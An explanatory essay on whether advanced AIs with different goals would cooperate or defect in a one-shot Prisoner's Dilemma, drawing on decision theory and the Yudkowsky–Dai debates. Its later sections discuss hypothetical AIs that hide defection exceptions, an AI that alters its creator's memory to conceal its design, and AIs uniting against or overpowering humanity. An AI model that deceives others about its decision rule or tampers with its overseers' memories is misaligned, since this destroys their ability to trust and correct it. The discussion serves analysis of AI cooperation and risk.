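# Would advanced AIs cooperate or defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma?

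## The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and the dispute over what AIs would do

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. According to Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner’s Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, discovered the game in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker named it in the first article about it. Since 2008, writers on AI have argued over whether two advanced AIs with different goals would cooperate or defect if they played the game once and never met again.

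The Prisoner's Dilemma is named after a story about two arrested accomplices who must each decide alone whether to testify against the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a version with specific prison terms in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008). Both men face a year in prison. Testifying takes a year off a man's own sentence and adds two years to his accomplice's. If both keep silent, each serves one year, and if both testify, each serves two. If only one testifies, he goes free and the other serves three.

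### Why defection dominates

The payoffs below have the same structure and are easier to calculate with. Higher numbers are better, and each number stands for everything the player cares about in that outcome.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, which is what game theorists mean when they say that defection dominates cooperation. B faces the same payoffs and defects too, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

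Defecting is still A's better choice when A is unsure what B will do. If q is the probability that B cooperates, A can expect 3q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, from defecting. The difference is 1 + q, which is positive for every q and grows as q grows. So evidence that B is trustworthy, taken on its own, increases A's gain from defecting.

This calculation uses the same q on both sides of the comparison, so it assumes that B is just as likely to cooperate if A defects as if A cooperates. People who argue for cooperation between AIs dispute that assumption but not the rest of the arithmetic.

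### What repetition changes

Defection stops being the obvious choice when the players expect to meet again, because a player who defects today can pay for it later. Take a policy of permanent retaliation: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect in every round after that. Let p be the probability, after any round, that another round follows. Two players who both follow the policy get 3 in every round for as long as the game lasts. In expectation that comes to 3 + 3p + 3p² and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − p). A player who defects now gets 5 at once and then 1 per round, or 5 + p/(1 − p) in all. Cooperation holds up if

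3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, so p must be at least 1/2. When p is 0.9, continued cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. When p is 0.2, cooperation is worth 3.75 and defection 5.25.

More forgiving policies sustain cooperation only if the game is expected to last longer. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, requires p to be at least 2/3 with these payoffs. A player who defects against tit-for-tat can restore cooperation by cooperating in the next round, which yields 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. The second round happens only with probability p, so defecting gains nothing if 3 + 3p ≥ 5.

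Impatience has the same effect as a higher chance that the game ends. If another round has an 80% chance of happening and a player values a payoff in that round at 60% of the same payoff now, the next round counts for only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 as much as the current one, and even the threat of permanent retaliation fails to sustain cooperation.

In *Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (2009), the computer engineer Wei Dai reports Yudkowsky's claim that truly one-shot dilemmas are very rare in real life. Dai agrees, but adds that the same problem arises in a repeated game whenever the game is too likely to end after the current round or the players discount the future too steeply. Two AIs that had traded for years would therefore face something close to the one-shot problem as soon as each thought they probably wouldn't trade again, perhaps because one expected to overpower the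 other or because its operators planned to replace it.

Reputation can partly substitute for the prospect of meeting again. A commenter on Dai's post imagined playing once against an agent with a long record of cooperating with those who cooperate. Another commenter objected that enough public one-shot games are essentially a repeated game. Dai objected that the record is ambiguous. The agent may be a conditional cooperator, which cooperates only if it concludes that the other player will too, or it may only want others to think so. The two kinds of agent would act differently in a game whose result nobody else will learn, and that is when a player needs to know which kind it faces.

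A game with a known last round raises a separate difficulty. Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), concerns a game of exactly 100 rounds. Nobody can retaliate after round 100, so by the dominance argument both players defect in that round. Both can foresee this, so nothing they do in round 99 affects round 100, and they defect in round 99 as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Several readers answered that real players seldom know which round is the last, and the argument cannot start unless they do. Others pointed out that it requires both players to be certain that the other reasons this way, and a player who cooperates in the first round removes that certainty. Neither reply helps in a single game, because there is no later round in which a surprising act of cooperation could bring a benefit.

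### A dilemma between players who share no values

People often cooperate with strangers, but this is weaker evidence about what an AI would do than it seems. Yudkowsky complains that the story of the two prisoners requires readers to pretend to be wholly selfish, which they can't do. They feel some sympathy for the man who would serve three years, which changes the payoffs.

The dilemma disappears if a player cares enough about the other's payoff, even if they care more about their own. If the numbers in the table are dollars, and A values a dollar for B at w times a dollar for A, then against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w to A and defecting is worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w. Cooperating is better in both cases when w is above 2/3. A person who cooperates in a laboratory game for dollars may therefore not be facing a dilemma,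 because they may value the other player's money this much.

*The True Prisoner's Dilemma* removes sympathy for the other player by replacing the accomplice with a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary agent that cares only about how many paperclips exist. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only a certain substance can cure, and the maximizer can turn the same substance into paperclips. The two sides have never met before and will never meet again. Each gets one chance to seize extra substance, but seizing destroys some of it. If neither side seizes any, two billion people live and the maximizer gains two paperclips. If only the humans do, three billion people live and the maximizer gains nothing. If only the maximizer does, nobody is saved and it gains three paperclips. If both do, one billion people live and the maximizer gains one paperclip.

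Here most readers really do prefer to defect when the other player cooperates. A billion lives are at stake on one side and two paperclips on the other. The maximizer feels neither pleasure at gaining paperclips nor pain at betrayal, and it cares as little about human deaths as humans care about its paperclips. But both sides do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

One commenter, who teaches game theory, replied that the payoffs already reflect everything a player cares about, including the other player's welfare, and that the textbooks say so. Yudkowsky answered that telling students this doesn't work if the standard example keeps prompting them to think of money or years in prison. That seems right, and his example is also useful outside the classroom, because if two AIs with nothing in common cooperate in a game like this one, kindness can't be the explanation.

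Some readers took the example as an argument for defecting, but Yudkowsky replied that he had not said he would defect. Any reason he had for cooperating must then come from how each side reasons about the other, which is a question for decision theory.

### Causal, evidential and timeless decision theory

Decision theorists usually compare decision rules using Newcomb's Problem. A player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that holds $1,000. A highly reliable predictor, conventionally called Omega, has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Given what is already inside, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, but nearly all players who take only the closed box leave with $1 million.

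**Causal decision theory (CDT)** is the rule of choosing the act with the best causal effects. The philosopher Jim Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, adds that this holds even when the act is a sign of bad outcomes it doesn't cause. The agent lists the ways the outcomes it cares about might depend on its act, gives each a probability, and picks the act with the highest expected value. In the one-shot dilemma, the only two possibilities to list are "B cooperates" and "B defects". A's choice causes neither, so their probabilities stay the same whichever act A considers, and the expected values are again 3q for cooperating and 1 + 4q for defecting. A CDT agent therefore always defects in the standard one-shot game, and it takes both boxes in Newcomb's Problem.

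An agent that follows **evidential decision theory (EDT)** chooses the act it would most like to learn it had performed. It replaces the single q with the probability that B cooperates given that A cooperates and the probability that B cooperates given that A defects. It cooperates if the first is sufficiently higher than the second. It also takes one box from Omega. Critics object that an EDT agent will avoid a harmless act merely because it is a symptom of something bad.

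Yudkowsky proposed **timeless decision theory (TDT)**, which he summarizes in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) as choosing as though one controlled the output of an abstract computation rather than a single physical act. Two calculators that add the same numbers show the same sum, though neither affects the other. Similarly, a decision procedure's output may appear in several places: in the agent, in Omega's prediction of the agent, or in another agent that reasons alike. A TDT agent chooses as if it were settling all of those outputs at once. The choices are logically dependent, meaning that they are correlated because similar reasoning produces them, not because one causes the other.

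Yudkowsky claims in *Timeless Decision Theory* that a TDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's Problem and cooperates with another TDT agent in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In Solomon's Problem, where an act is a symptom of a bad outcome but doesn't cause it, a TDT agent acts as a CDT agent would. Functional and updateless decision theory are closely related to TDT, and the differences among the three seldom matter in the one-shot dilemma.

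If B's choice depends on nothing that A, a TDT agent, computes, only the dominance argument is left, and A defects. Yudkowsky applies the same condition in the comments on *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, where he says he would cooperate with the paperclip maximizer if he thought it would take one box in a Newcomb's Problem where he played Omega. He would expect to gain by cooperating only because he expected the maximizer's choice to track his own.

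### What AIs can do that people cannot

People have little evidence for predicting how a stranger will choose, but AIs differ from people in several ways that might give them more.

Anyone with access to an AI's files can copy it. If two exact copies receive the same input and neither uses any randomness, they make the same choice, so one can't defect while the other cooperates. But AIs with different goals are not exact copies, and it is hard to say how similar two AIs would have to be for the same conclusion to hold.

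Another party might also inspect an AI. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) notes that defection dominates when the players are opaque to each other, but that programs can in principle be fully transparent to one another. People can only partly read each other's intentions, through tone of voice and facial expression, so they use contracts, treaties and audits to make commitments credible. The contrast is weaker for current systems because, as Levine also says, present training methods produce AIs whose own engineers often can't understand how they think. Someone with a complete copy of a model's files may therefore still be far from knowing what the model will do.

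Finally, engineers can rebuild an AI but not a human negotiator. Dai passes on a suggestion from Tim Freeman, a participant in an earlier online discussion, that an AI could build its replacement jointly with the other side and then hand over everything it owned to the new agent.

### The dispute

Yudkowsky expects two sufficiently capable agents to cooperate through good reasoning. They would recognise that their choices are interdependent, or model each other well enough to make them interdependent, and each would cooperate because it gets more of what it wants that way. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces a similar argument to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and proves that certain programs able to read each other's code cooperate. In a 2009 post, Dai had come to accept taking one box in Newcomb's Problem but was still not ready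 to cooperate in the one-shot dilemma, because Newcomb's Problem stipulates that Omega sees through any deception. In the dilemma, a paperclip maximizer has every reason to pose as a conditional cooperator and then defect, so its opponent has to check. If checking takes more resources than cooperation would gain, the two can't cooperate. Yudkowsky and Dai would both have an AI cooperate only with a partner whose cooperation depends on its own. They disagree about whether good reasoning is enough to establish that about a stranger or whether it takes verification. If it takes verification, the outcome depends on what verification can show about an AI and the resources it requires.

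## Whether similar reasoning is enough for cooperation

Two players who can't inspect each other can still use their own reasoning about the game as evidence of what the other will do. Barasz and colleagues credit Rapoport with an early form of the argument that this evidence can be enough for cooperation. Hofstadter gives the best-known version in *Metamagical Themas* (1985) and describes what happened when he tried it on his friends.

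### The symmetry argument

Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each for a single choice, C or D. He would match each choice against the other nineteen, using the standard payoffs in dollars. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. He asked them not to consult anyone and to care only about their own winnings.

He hoped they would reason as follows. If reasoning alone determines what to do, every rational player will reach the same answer, just as a girl in New Hampshire and a boy in California both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, without influencing each other. So rational players will either all cooperate or all defect, and since each would rather have $57 than $19, they will all cooperate.

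Hofstadter accepts that a player can't change the others' answers, which are already in envelopes on the table. But her reasoning can change what she expects those answers to be, just as a girl who checks her work and corrects her answer from 49 to 39 changes what she expects the other children's answers to be. Hofstadter also considers whether two players could do better by randomizing. If both cooperate with probability p, each can expect a payoff of 1 + 3p − p², which rises until p reaches 1, so they do best by cooperating for certain.

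The argument works only if every player is rational and relies on the others to be rational, relies on them to rely on everyone else being rational, and so on without end. Hofstadter calls such players superrational.

Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected, earning $43 each, and six cooperated, earning $15 each. The cooperators he quotes had reasons other than expecting everyone to reason alike. One flipped a coin, and another didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. Scott Buresh did assume that everyone thought as he did. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he estimated that six or seven people would cooperate. He then worked out that defecting would earn him about three times as much as cooperating, and defected. Hofstadter points out that this calculation favors defection whatever the estimate, because it treats Buresh's choice as independent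 of everyone else's.

*Superrationality*, a 2006 mailing-list message, treats the friends' refusal as strong evidence against the idea, along with the lack of experts using it twenty years later. Neither is strong evidence about AIs, since the argument applied only to players who meet the condition. But a player cannot tell from the argument alone whether it is in a group of such players.

Smarter players may not find this easier. Hofstadter describes a game devised by Bob Wolf in which twenty people each decide whether to push a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is worth more than pushing only if there is more than a 10% chance that all nineteen others hold back. If they decide independently, each must be about 89% likely to do so. A player who wavers slightly will realize that the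 others are probably wavering too, and so will waver more. Hofstadter calls this reverberant doubt, and he suspects that a group of sharp logicians would succumb to it faster than a group of amiable slow thinkers. Wolf's game is easier than the Prisoner's Dilemma because nobody gains by pushing if the others hold back.

### Copies and imperfect replicas

The philosopher David Lewis accepted much of this reasoning but still favored defecting. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) rewrites the dilemma so that each prisoner can take $1,000 from a transparent box, and each gets a further $1 million if and only if the other leaves his thousand. Newcomb's Problem is the same except that the million depends on a prediction that the player will leave the thousand. One way to predict a person's choice is to watch a replica of him make the same choice, and the other prisoner is such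 a replica, though usually a rough one.

Prisoners who reason only roughly alike can still have enough reason to cooperate. Suppose each can take or leave $1,000, and each receives $1 million if the other leaves the thousand. If they choose alike with probability q, leaving the thousand has an expected value of q × $1 million, and taking it has an expected value of $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1 million. Leaving it is worth more whenever q exceeds 0.5005. By the same reasoning, anyone who would take one box from a fairly unreliable Omega in Newcomb's problem should cooperate at these stakes with a partner whose choice matches their own only slightly more often than chance.

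José Luis Bermúdez disputes that Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma are the same problem, and *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) defends Lewis against him. If Lewis is right, Dai can't justify taking one box but refusing to cooperate merely because the problems look different. He has to rely, as he does, on the paperclip maximizer's motive to deceive him.

The most favorable case for cooperation is a game between exact copies that know they are copies, and so know that they will choose alike. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) imagines having an exact double in another half of the universe. If he wants a bird dead there, he need only throw a stone the right way here, because his double is certain to throw one too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it is as good a way to get things done as causing. Experimenters can now set up such a game by having a language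 model play against a copy of itself.

Lewis nevertheless thinks it is rational to defect, however alike the players are and however certain they are that they will choose alike. With the standard payoffs, a CDT agent that is 99% sure its copy will defect values cooperating at 0.03 and defecting at 1.04, so it defects. A critic can object that 0.03 is the wrong number, because an agent that cooperates with an exact copy always gets 3. The causal decision theorist replies that the agent's options have to be compared with the copy's choice held fixed. The agent that defected got 1, and if it had cooperated while the copy still defected, it would have got 0. The calculation with q treats one's own cooperation as evidence that the other player will cooperate. A causal decision theorist doesn't think that evidence is a reason to cooperate unless cooperating causes the other player to cooperate.

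Two copies of a CDT agent defect against each other, while two copies of a TDT agent cooperate. Being copies guarantees that their choices match, but whether they cooperate depends on the decision rule they share. Predicting what AIs will do doesn't require deciding which players are rational, a word the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry puts in quotation marks when it describes those who defect.

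Two AIs may not need to be exact copies for their choices to match. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay defending the symmetry argument, says that a replica with different hair or different tastes in food is still a replica if it decides about Prisoner's Dilemmas in the same way. That seems right, and it means that an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants cures could be near-copies for this purpose. The essay also claims that two rational players must decide in the same way. This is much less convincing, because CDT and TDT each have defenders who consider their rule the rational one. Lewis notes that players can be alike because they are prone to the same kinds of irrationality. So the two AIs need to share a decision procedure, whether or not anyone calls it rational.

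### How alike the players must be

In August 2009, in reply to Dai, Yudkowsky stated the single rule that TDT applies to both exact and rough copies. The agent cooperates if and only if choosing "cooperate" as the output of its own algorithm makes it sufficiently more likely, given the payoffs, that the other player's algorithm also outputs "cooperate". He stressed that a TDT agent won't cooperate with every agent it knows to follow TDT. If the other TDT agent mistakenly believes that its opponent's decision is unconnected to its own, it will defect, and a TDT agent that knows this will defect too.

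The payoffs determine how much more likely is sufficient. Suppose that B's choice matches A's with probability q, whichever way A chooses. If A cooperates, B cooperates with probability q, so A can expect 3q. If A defects, B defects with probability q and cooperates with probability 1 − q, so A can expect q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. Cooperating is better if

3q > 5 − 4q,

so q must exceed 5/7, or about 71%.

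The threshold for cooperation varies a lot from game to game. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. Then q, the probability that both players make the same choice, must exceed (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)). In Yudkowsky's game between humans and the paperclip maximizer, the threshold is 3/4 for both sides. In Lewis's game, it is 0.5005, because defecting adds very little to a player's payoff compared with the gain from mutual cooperation.

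Using a single q assumes that B is as likely to match A's defection as A's cooperation. More generally, let a be the probability that B cooperates if A cooperates, and b the probability that B cooperates if A defects. A should cooperate if 3a > 1 + 4b. If b is 10%, a only has to exceed 47%. If b is 50% or more, no value of a is high enough. So a TDT agent has least reason to cooperate with a player who would probably cooperate even if the agent defected.

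These agents therefore need not be kind, even to kind players. *Cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma*, a 2024 blog post by Technically Exists, says that a player that always cooperates is more like a sign with the word "cooperate" on it than an agent, and that there is no advantage in rewarding a sign. Nate Soares complains that people nonetheless imagine such agents as friendly toward one another. He argues that a paperclip maximizer of this type cooperates only when that gets it more paperclips, and that if people release one without understanding it, it gains nothing by sparing them.

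Two AIs from different developers will fall somewhere between copies and strangers. Suppose that with probability s the same reasoning determines both choices, and that otherwise B chooses independently and cooperates half the time. The choices then match with probability (1 + s)/2, which exceeds 5/7 only if s is above 3/7, or about 43%. This threshold for s falls to 1/3 if B would otherwise always defect, and rises to 1/2 if B would otherwise always cooperate. Such values seem possible for two models that a single company trained by similar methods, but they are a lot to assume about an AI of unknown origin.

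Nobody has a reliable way to estimate s. A TDT agent can't estimate it by counting how often two kinds of agent have chosen alike, because the rule concerns only matches that arise from logical dependence. According to Technically Exists, functional decision theory has the same difficulty because it needs a model of which outputs depend on which, and as of 2024 there was no fully general method for producing one. Until such a method exists, an AI that follows such a rule has to guess the number its choice depends on.

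### Whether everyone already assumes correlation

In the 2009 discussion, Dai objected that the people who build the AIs don't have logically related minds, so each would want his own AI to defect. Yudkowsky answered that Dai was contradicting himself. Dai had applied one line of reasoning to every builder and concluded that they would all make the same choice, which makes sense only if their decisions are closely related. Anyone who predicts that strangers will defect is already guessing that most of their algorithms give the same output. So in Yudkowsky's view, logical dependence doesn't require one AI to study the other's source code, because ordinary predictions about how others will reason involve it too.

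Yudkowsky's example was a series of one-shot dealings between civilizations in different parts of the universe. He said that if Dai saw the first three end in mutual cooperation, Dai would concede the point and expect the same from the fourth. Yudkowsky would admit he had been wrong if the first three ended in mutual defection. Neither of them needs signals to pass between the pairs of civilizations to draw this inference. They must be assuming that different species end up performing similar computations, as they would if they factored 123,456 in distant galaxies.

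This is a good argument against calling the players' decisions independent, but it doesn't favor cooperation. By Yudkowsky's own account, three mutual defections would be as informative as three mutual cooperations. Of the 190 possible pairs among Hofstadter's friends, 106 (56%) made the same choice, but in 91 of those 106 pairs both people defected.

Even if most AIs choose alike, one AI's choice may be no guide to the others'. Suppose that 95% of AIs defect because the dominance argument persuades them, and that the rest cooperate for unrelated reasons. Two AIs picked at random will make the same choice about 90% of the time, which is above 5/7. Yet an AI that reasons in some third way, and whose choice is therefore no guide to theirs, has a 5% chance of meeting a cooperator whatever it does. Its expected payoff is 0.15 if it cooperates and 1.2 if it defects. The 5/7 threshold applies only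 if the match would hold whichever way the AI chose. Dai can therefore predict near-universal defection, and concede that this prediction assumes similar reasoning, without giving a TDT agent any reason to cooperate.

Yudkowsky accepted that if agents start out highly uncorrelated, the rare agents among them that use timeless decision theory (TDT) will correctly defect. His case therefore depends on how many agents use TDT. He expected a large share to do so, because he thought a wide variety of starting points would converge on it. Even an agent that strictly follows causal decision theory would in some cases rewrite itself to cooperate. If it can change its code at 7am and expects others to examine the code afterwards, it gains by becoming an agent that cooperates with those who look after 7am if they cooperate with it, because what they see is an effect of the change.

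Dai replied that this works only if others can see the change. If an AI has no trustworthy way to show that it has rewritten itself, others must treat it the same whether or not it has, so an agent that starts out always defecting gains nothing by switching. Yudkowsky agreed that pure CDT agents wouldn't become pure TDT agents, and would cooperate only with those who saw their code after the change. But he answered that people, who will design the AIs, aren't pure CDT agents, since most of them feel at least some pull toward taking one box when the stakes are high enough. Because this argument is about human designers, we can infer little from it about an AI from elsewhere, and Dai had asked specifically about two AIs from different planets, either of which might be able to fake whatever evidence the other relied on. Even among human designers, some might build in a hidden exception for the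 one-shot dilemma, which would lower q for everyone else.

Another participant doubted that two TDT agents would settle on full cooperation, even if each knew the other was one. If A always cooperates and B defects with probability d, A's expected payoff is 3(1 − d) and B's is 3 + 2d. When d is 1/2, A expects 1.5 and B expects 4. Both do better than under mutual defection, and no other arrangement would make one better off without making the other worse off. A therefore has some reason to accept this arrangement, and B has some reason to hold out for it. Perfect symmetry would rule it out, because B can't demand better terms than A if the two reason identically. But AIs with different goals and resources aren't in perfectly symmetric positions, and the standard Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't specify how they would bargain.

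### The predictions on record

Yudkowsky's early predictions were confident about the principle but cautious about particular encounters. In 2008, he offered to cooperate with the paperclip maximizer only if he expected it to take one box from him in Newcomb's problem. In 2009, he saw no reason why two agents using timeless decision theory (TDT) would ever fail to cooperate if it was common knowledge between them that both used it. He gave no numerical forecast for AIs that meet as strangers. He thought the AIs themselves should work out what proportion of minds follow TDT, and at what payoffs that makes cooperation worthwhile.

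Other participants in the 2009 discussion were less guarded. Dai asked one of them whether two players would probably cooperate in a one-shot dilemma if each could build an AI with their own preferences and both knew this. The participant simply answered yes. Dai expected AIs that could not prove their source code to defect. He thought that even a TDT agent would "likely play defect" against an alien AI whose creator it knew nothing about, because he saw no reason for evolution to produce many creators who would build TDT agents.

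The question came up again in 2023, when Yudkowsky debated the hacker and entrepreneur George Hotz. Yudkowsky expected superintelligent AIs to find a way to divide resources without fighting, and Hotz doubted that they could trust each other enough. A listener who took Hotz's side described ten AIs that unite against humanity and promise never to betray one another. Nine then turn on the tenth, eight turn on the ninth, and so on. The same listener argued that an AI would have an incentive to lie about its code, and that sending its real code to a rival would be a security risk. Another listener answered that the AIs could appoint simpler programs to negotiate for them, but conceded that this helps only if the AIs can be expected to respect the result.

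*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, returns to Hofstadter's argument. It calls "suspect" the idea that two superintelligences would have no option but mutual defection, since no outside force imposes the loss on them and both would have a strong motive to find a way out. It claims that two superintelligent AIs could make and keep deals with each other, but that humans could not do so with an AI, because the methods require each party to read and understand the other's mind and verify certain complex properties of it. In 2009 Yudkowsky had criticized Dai for thinking that logical dependence could come only from a detailed examination of the other agent's code. The 2025 prediction is at least as confident as his earlier ones, but it concerns agents that can carry out such an examination.

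## Whether designers would build AIs that secretly defect

The arguments so far take each AI's decision rule as given, but a designer who expects her AI to play a one-shot dilemma must choose that rule before the game starts. In August 2009, Dai proposed a scenario in which this choice determines the outcome.

### Two designers and two hidden programs

Omega asks two skilled people to design one AI each. Each AI first faces some tests alone, including Newcomb's Problem. Then the two AIs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and neither can see the other's code. Each designer cares only about her own AI's total score. A CDT agent would defect in the dilemma, but she can't simply submit one because it would also take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem.

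Dai doesn't think it's irrational for a person to defect in a one-shot dilemma. He argued that if both designers would defect in person, each should also want her AI to defect, because the designers are the real players and the AIs only carry out their strategies. If the decision theory that does best on the other tests would make the AI cooperate here, the designer should add an exception for this game.

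The dominance argument supports him as long as neither designer's choice depends on the other's, because the choice of what to build is then itself a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs.

Yudkowsky replied that the exception is unnecessary, because a TDT agent will work out for itself when it should defect. He also argued that the exception wouldn't fool anyone, because if building a defector is the smart thing to do, AIs with good models of the world will expect to meet defectors and will defect against them.

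Dai couldn't see how a TDT agent would conclude that it should defect when both AIs use TDT and know it. The agent would have to believe either that the other AI doesn't use TDT, which is false, or that their choices are independent even though they follow the same theory. So it would cooperate, and a designer who wanted it to defect would have to override its decision.

Yudkowsky's reply works for a designer whose reasoning is typical. Whatever persuades her to add the exception will persuade other designers too, and their AIs will expect it. Dai was more worried about an atypical designer, such as one with a brain lesion that makes him defect unconsciously but leaves his skill at building AIs intact. If everyone else builds cooperators, his AI exploits them all and takes over the world. One participant answered that this man is merely lucky, and that other people can't copy his luck by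 giving themselves lesions, because that would be deliberate defection. Yudkowsky accepted that the lesion might be an advantage, but only if it was unpredictable and very rare. If enough designers defect, TDT agents can no longer be confident that they are facing one another, and they defect too.

Dai then changed the example to use stubbornness instead of a lesion. In this version, Yudkowsky is right and persuades everyone except Dai, who pretends to agree but builds an AI that follows TDT except that it defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The AI then alters Dai's memory so that he believes he built an ordinary TDT agent. No evidence remains, and his AI beats all the others. Dai asked why he should change his mind rather than win. He thought that somebody was bound to share his intuition and resist persuasion.

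Designers who would build AIs that secretly defect are a more serious worry than the lesion, because a large community of designers will probably contain a few of them. If there are many, Yudkowsky's answer still applies, but then the TDT agents defect and nobody gets the benefits of cooperation.

### Whether an AI would rewrite itself to cooperate

An AI that can rewrite itself doesn't have to keep the rule its designer chose. But Dai thought an agent that starts out always defecting would keep that rule unless others could see the change, and the payoffs show why.

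Suppose a CDT agent expects to meet a TDT agent that will cooperate with probability 0.6 whether or not the CDT agent rewrites itself. The CDT agent's expected payoff is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4 if it stays as it is, and 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 if it becomes an agent that cooperates in this game. Staying a defector is better whatever that probability is.

The agent does have a reason to change its code if the other player is a conditional cooperator that will see the new code. That player will defect against a defector and cooperate with another conditional cooperator, so the change raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 3. CDT itself recommends this change, because the new code causes the other player to cooperate. But Dai suspected that the agent would not become a full TDT agent as long as it saw any chance of meeting a player who couldn't know or guess its code.

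Yudkowsky pointed out that another agent might guess the code without seeing it, and might cooperate only if it expected the rewrite. Dai answered that this is already TDT reasoning. If the guess is based on what CDT agents are generally like, this agent's next action doesn't affect it, so a CDT agent will treat the guess as fixed. Yudkowsky's own account supports Dai here, since he said that a CDT agent treats estimates from the general population as knowledge that others had before the rewrite.

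Dai also sketched the agent he thought a CDT agent would turn into, and called its rule exceptionless decision theory, or XDT. In each situation, the AI works out what its creator would have entered in a giant lookup table, given unlimited time and computing power, and does that. Dai conjectured that if the creator followed TDT, the AI would behave like a TDT agent. If the creator followed CDT, the AI would take one box in Newcomb's Problem but still defect in the one-shot dilemma, without needing a special exception. If nobody can tell XDT and TDT agents apart before the game, an XDT agent does at least as well as a TDT agent in the same world. But a world full of XDT agents does worse than a world full of TDT agents.

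Yudkowsky complained that the rule hid all the difficulty in working out what the creator would want. He also noted that an AI following a table written by a CDT agent takes one box only if Omega learns about the table after the agent writes it. If Omega predicts from the creator's code as it stood five seconds earlier, the AI takes both boxes. This is a good reason not to admire the rule, but an AI that follows it is no less dangerous to a TDT agent in a game with hidden code.

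Dai therefore thought that convergence on one decision theory was not enough for cooperation. Two AIs from different planets might each believe that all good reasoners arrive at the same theory. But if following that theory meant cooperating because of this belief alone, either designer could have done better by secretly building their AI to defect in this situation.

### What a hidden defector gains

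The damage secret exceptions do depends on how common they are. Suppose a share p of AIs are TDT agents and the rest always defect. Everyone knows p, but nobody can tell which kind of AI they are facing. The TDT agents reason alike, so they all cooperate or all defect. If they cooperate, each gets 3 against another TDT agent and 0 against a defector, for an average of 3p. If they defect, everyone gets 1. Cooperating is therefore better for them when p is above 1/3.

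A hidden defector in the same population gets 1 + 4p on average, which is 1 + p more than a cooperating TDT agent gets.

| Share of TDT agents | What TDT agents do | Payoff to a TDT agent | Payoff to a hidden defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | Cooperate | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 60% | Cooperate | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 90% | Cooperate | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 99% | Cooperate | 2.97 | 4.96 |

When p is 90%, a TDT agent has no reason to imitate the defectors, because if it defected, the other TDT agents would too, and its payoff would fall from 2.7 to 1. But a designer whose choice doesn't affect anyone else's gets 4.6 by building a defector but only 2.7 by building a TDT agent.

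Dai noted that TDT agents need common knowledge of the relevant probabilities and payoffs, so even they may fail to cooperate when p is well above 1/3.

The threshold of 1/3 also doesn't account for what happens after the game. Dai argued that if defectors can use their gains to reproduce or gather more resources, the threshold must be close to 1, because even a single defector could start a chain reaction that ends with defectors holding everything. Suppose that each kind of AI multiplies in proportion to its average payoff, and the TDT agents cooperate as long as p is above 1/3. If the TDT agents start at 90% of the population, their share falls below 1/3 after five rounds. Starting at 99% delays this only until the tenth round.

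TDT agents that foresaw this would stop cooperating sooner. One way to represent their reasoning is to include the later harm in the payoff for cooperating with a defector. If that payoff is S instead of 0, cooperating is better when

3p + (1 − p)S > 1,

so p must exceed (1 − S)/(3 − S). When S is −20, the threshold is about 91%, and when S is −200, it is about 99%.

Dai thought it unlikely that nearly all skilled designers would adopt TDT. He expected TDT agents to cooperate when they had a lot to gain and little to lose, and to defect otherwise. This limits what hidden defectors can take, but they still come out ahead. TDT agents would also be least likely to cooperate in the encounters that matter most, where the winner could use its gains to overpower everyone else.

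### Two TDT agents and one CDT agent

Dai found a version of the problem with only three players, which later writers call 2TDT-1CDT. Omega has two TDT agents that can't rewrite themselves. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples. A designer submits a third AI, and Omega shows that AI's code to the two TDT agents. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a one-shot dilemma, without telling either which opponent it has.

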